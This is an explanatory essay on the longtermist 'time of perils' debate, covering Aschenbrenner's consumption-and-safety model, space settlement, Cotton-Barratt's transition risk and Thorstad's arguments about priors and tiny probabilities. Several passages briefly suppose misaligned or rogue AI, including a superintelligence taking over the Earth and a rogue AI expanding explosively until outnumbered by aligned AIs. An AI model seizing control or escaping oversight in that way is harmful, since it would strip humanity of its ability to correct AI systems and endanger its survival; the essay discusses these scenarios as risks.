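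Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a more definite mechanism in 2020, which Thorstad considers among the best arguments for the time of perils. As people grow richer, each increase in consumption adds less to their lives, while they would lose more in a catastrophe. They should therefore devote more of their resources to safety. Some economists expect pollution to follow a similar pattern, called the environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a country industrialises and falling once it is rich.

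Aschenbrenner's model divides the economy into one sector that produces consumption goods and another that produces safety. The output of each depends on its technology and on how many people work in it. The existential risk at any time is

risk = δ × C^ε / H^β

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption and quadrupling safety halves the risk. Aschenbrenner proves that under a range of conditions, a society that allocates its resources optimally will invest in safety fast enough to drive risk towards zero. Risk may rise for several centuries first, but humanity then has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

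Humanity's chance of never going extinct depends heavily on how fast the risk falls, even if the risk eventually approaches zero. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every century, the chance is about 65%. If it instead falls by 1% of its current level each century, the chance is less than one in a billion.

Thorstad doubts that the model describes the risks that worry pessimists most. Consumption drives climate change, but bioterrorism and rogue AI become more dangerous as technology advances, whether or not people consume more. Technology can't simply replace C in the formula, because both sectors use it and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer them towards it, and Ord and others think developing one would be a bad idea.

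The model also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, which Aschenbrenner acknowledges may be false. Every country would prefer that others pay for safety, and politicians have little reason to fund benefits that arrive long after the next election. Aschenbrenner allows for people's impatience but not for these two obstacles.

These objections undermine the proof, but they don't show that risk will stay high. One reader of Thorstad's argument pointed out that engineers routinely make complex machines such as aircraft and rockets thousands of times less likely to fail. A fall in existential risk on that scale is therefore not absurd, although humanity couldn't learn from its own extinction the way engineers learn from crashes.

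Settling other planets would protect humanity from disasters that strike only one planet. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20% risk per century, the chance that all ten would perish in the same century would be about one in ten million. The risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes are nearly independent between planets, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand this century, so removing them would lower his estimate of total existential risk from one in six, or 16.67%, to 16.66%.

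Human-made threats could spread between settlements. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, and he thinks terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth could probably send their pathogen beyond it. Settlements in different star systems might have years of warning, but Thorstad expects that establishing them will take many millennia. At 20% risk per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving two millennia. One critic thought Thorstad far too confident about the limits of technology over such a long period.

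Carl Shulman gave more concrete reasons why risk could fall in an online reply to another critic of longtermism. Wealth and technology could protect people from natural disasters and nuclear winter, while cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Local production could help economies recover from disruption. Aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, could block AI that does not, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a robust state.

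The critic had argued that old threats linger, new ones keep appearing, and dangerous technology becomes easier to obtain. Another reader added that a growing population makes this worse, because safety standards good enough for ten laboratories handling deadly pathogens might not be enough for a hundred. A third thought misaligned AI alone might leave a risk of 1% to 5% per century. The reply was that a rogue AI can grow explosively only while there are unclaimed resources, and that it would be outnumbered in a society with trillions of aligned AIs, so the remaining risk might be closer to one in a million per century.

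### The role of advanced AI

Much of Shulman's case depends on AI, which Thorstad leaves out of his papers. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he acknowledges the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. He sets it aside because it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. In the online discussion of his argument, he agreed that many longtermists rely on AI to end the perils, and suggested that if the other arguments fail, it becomes more important to check whether they are right about AI.

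Later replies put more weight on advanced AI. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity won't survive in the long run without "a real game-changer". In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all its competitors might be one, because it could neutralise the other existential risks. Bentham's Bulldog also sees a non-trivial chance that very advanced AI would practically eliminate the possibility of extinction for billions of years. Neither gives a detailed argument that such an AI is likely to be built or to be benign. An all-powerful AI with bad values might keep humanity alive for ever but permanently destroy its potential, which would be an existential catastrophe.

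Leaving AI out is nevertheless a serious limitation of Thorstad's case. Many pessimists attribute a large part of today's risk to AI, and some expect it to make later centuries safe. The weaknesses in the arguments from wisdom, economic growth and space settlement are little evidence against their view.

### Dangers that humanity faces only once

If AI is the main danger, a constant risk per century may also be the wrong way to describe it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose argument Rendall adopts, distinguishes a state risk, which lasts as long as a condition does, from a transition risk, which people run once while passing through a change. On a boat, the chance of falling overboard at any moment is a state risk, and the chance of falling in while putting up the sail is a transition risk.

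Cotton-Barratt imagines that putting up the sail carries a 50% risk, that the boat is otherwise safe, and that nobody knows when the crew will try. He gives the attempt a 1/3 chance in the next century, so the risk for that century is one in six. If the crew don't try then, the chance of an attempt is 1/4 in the century after, then 1/5, and so on. If the risk stayed at one in six, the crew would have about one chance in 80 million of surviving a hundred centuries. Their actual chance is 51%, because they only have to put up the sail once. If they do survive that long, their risk in the following century is only about 0.02%.

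A sceptic objected that humanity has always been passing through changes, and asked why this one should be different. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a sudden change, but their danger has lasted ever since. Cotton-Barratt agreed that nuclear risk is mainly a state risk, and said that the sail was not meant as an argument that risk will fall. He thinks most AI risk is a transition risk. Even if he is right, risk per century could stay high if an equally dangerous new technology arrived every century.

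Rendall adds that some suspected dangers may not exist at all. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it won't kill anyone in any century, so uncertainty about whether it is possible shouldn't count as a new risk each century.

Surviving for many centuries would also be evidence that the risk had been low. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The risk this century is then about 10%. Humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries at the higher risk and a 99.9% chance at the lower. If it did survive, the odds would be about nine to one that the lower risk was the true one, and the risk for the next century would be only about 2%.

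One reader made a similar point by imagining someone who wakes from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century. It would be strange for the sleeper to assume the new century was as dangerous as the 21st. But in the example with two worlds, the risk never changes, and the estimate of it falls only because survival is evidence about which world humanity is in.

### What a small credence achieves

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related result about discount rates, which economists use to reduce the value of later benefits. If the right rate is unknown and one averages over the possibilities, the lowest possible rate largely determines the average in the long run. The same is true of extinction risk, because the chance of surviving a high risk every century soon becomes too small to affect the average.

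Rendall applies this result to two estimates of extinction risk. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, put the risk at 0.1% a year, while the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Humanity's chance of surviving ten thousand years is about one in 22,000 at Stern's rate, but 37% at a tenth of that rate. If the two rates are equally likely, the chance is about 18%. A constant rate of about 0.017% a year, much closer to the lower rate than to Stern's, would give the same chance.

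Economists have debated whether Weitzman averaged the right quantity, since Gollier showed that the highest discount rate dominates under another criterion. That puzzle doesn't arise here, because the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances at each rate of risk, weighted by how likely each rate is.

Reducing this century's risk can be worth little even when the future is worth a lot. In the two-world example, the future is worth 4v if the risk is always 20% and 9,999v if it is always 0.01%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected value of the future is about 5,000v, but a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth only 0.1v. The cut removes two percentage points of risk in the dangerous world, where F, the value of surviving the century, is only 5v. In the safe world, F is 10,000v, but the cut lowers risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

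Multiplying the average cut of about one percentage point by the average F would give about 50v, 500 times too much. One forum reader warned against this mistake, which combines the large cut from dangerous worlds with the long future from safe ones.

For prevention to be much more valuable, longtermists need some credence in a third possibility, that risk is high now and will be low later. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 200v. A 1% credence in that possibility contributes 2v to the expected value of the cut, twenty times what the cut is worth if risk never changes. A credence of one in a million contributes only 0.0002v. If the later risk is one in a million per century instead, these contributions rise to 200v and 0.02v.

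Rendall quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how likely the third possibility is, because humanity could also survive that long if the risk is already very low. In that case, there is little risk to reduce this century.

### Thorstad's answers and the dispute over priors

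When a reader of the original argument asked about a small chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance could make prevention astronomically valuable on many assumptions, and he gave four answers.

If credence in the time of perils is small, the value of prevention still falls by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the best longtermist project looks 10^15 times better than the best way of helping people now. A credence of 10^-5 reduces that advantage to 10^10, and doubts about ethical theory, or about whether the future will be good at all, may reduce it further. Thorstad calls this strategy "shedding zeroes" in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), and also pursues it in a book manuscript, *Beyond longtermism*. He adds that some philosophers ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, which Bradley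 Monton sets at 5 × 10^-16. The probability that every assumption in a long, doubtful chain is true could fall below even that. How much this helps Thorstad depends on how large the initial advantage was.

Thorstad also warns that risk might fall but flare up occasionally. Suppose the post-peril risk is 0.01% in 99 of every 100 centuries and 20% in the other. The future after the perils is then worth about 480v, instead of 9,999v with no flare-ups. Thorstad thinks it is hard to rule out such flare-ups without relying on superintelligent AI, because people will continue to invent destructive technologies and some leaders will be reckless.

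Thorstad's remaining answers were that the time of perils hypothesis needs positive arguments and is very unlikely without them. Under the hypothesis, existential risk has risen recently and is still rising, but will soon drop to an almost unnoticeable level and stay there for ever. Few quantities in nature behave like this. He suggested that someone who had heard no arguments for the hypothesis might give it a probability of less than one in a million, or even one in a billion.

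Another reader replied that permanently high risk would be just as surprising. If risk had been 20% per century throughout the roughly 6,000 years of civilisation, humanity would have had only about one chance in 650,000 of surviving. Anyone who thinks the risk is high now must therefore accept that it has risen sharply, and the remaining question is whether it will stay high or fall again. The reader saw no strong reason to favour permanently high risk, and would give the time of perils hypothesis a probability of at least 10% unless there were positive arguments for the alternatives.

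Others objected that longtermists need the period of peril to be short and the later risk to be very low, which is only one of many ways risk could fall. If large changes in risk are rare, the present level will probably last for some time. A steady upward trend would also keep risk high, and if risk rises and falls over long periods, the danger will return. One objector doubted that studying these general patterns was worth much, because they ignore technology, which drives the risk.

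The reader admitted to overlooking the possibility that risk could rise and fall, and conceded that such considerations might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence that the time of perils hypothesis is false. That leaves a credence of 0.1% to 10% in the hypothesis, far above one in a million. If risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, this credence adds between 0.2v and 20v to the value of a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk. If risk falls to one in a million, it adds between 20v and 2,000v.

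Thorstad replied in December 2025 to Bentham's Bulldog and the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell. Yetter-Chappell had argued that it isn't enough to call the case for the time of perils "inconclusive", because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad answered that the probability needs an argument. Prevention is most valuable under versions of the hypothesis in which risk is 10% to 20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stays that low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He did not think it obvious that this combination deserved a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

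To show how low probabilities can be, Thorstad imagined a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would readily give this a probability below 10^-100. People can invent countless such predictions, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. Yetter-Chappell replied that the carols were far less credible than the time of perils, and that the 1% figure only illustrated how expected value works. Another reader pointed out that most people want humanity to survive and may work to keep existential risk low, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to bring about the carols. This gives the time of perils some support that an arbitrary prediction lacks, though it doesn't show that people will succeed.

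In the same discussion, Thorstad explained that he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because their arguments would not adequately support a figure as low as 10^-100. Yetter-Chappell's objection therefore has some force against the papers. They give reasons to doubt several arguments for a fall in risk, but a longtermist who gives the time of perils a 1% chance can accept all those reasons.
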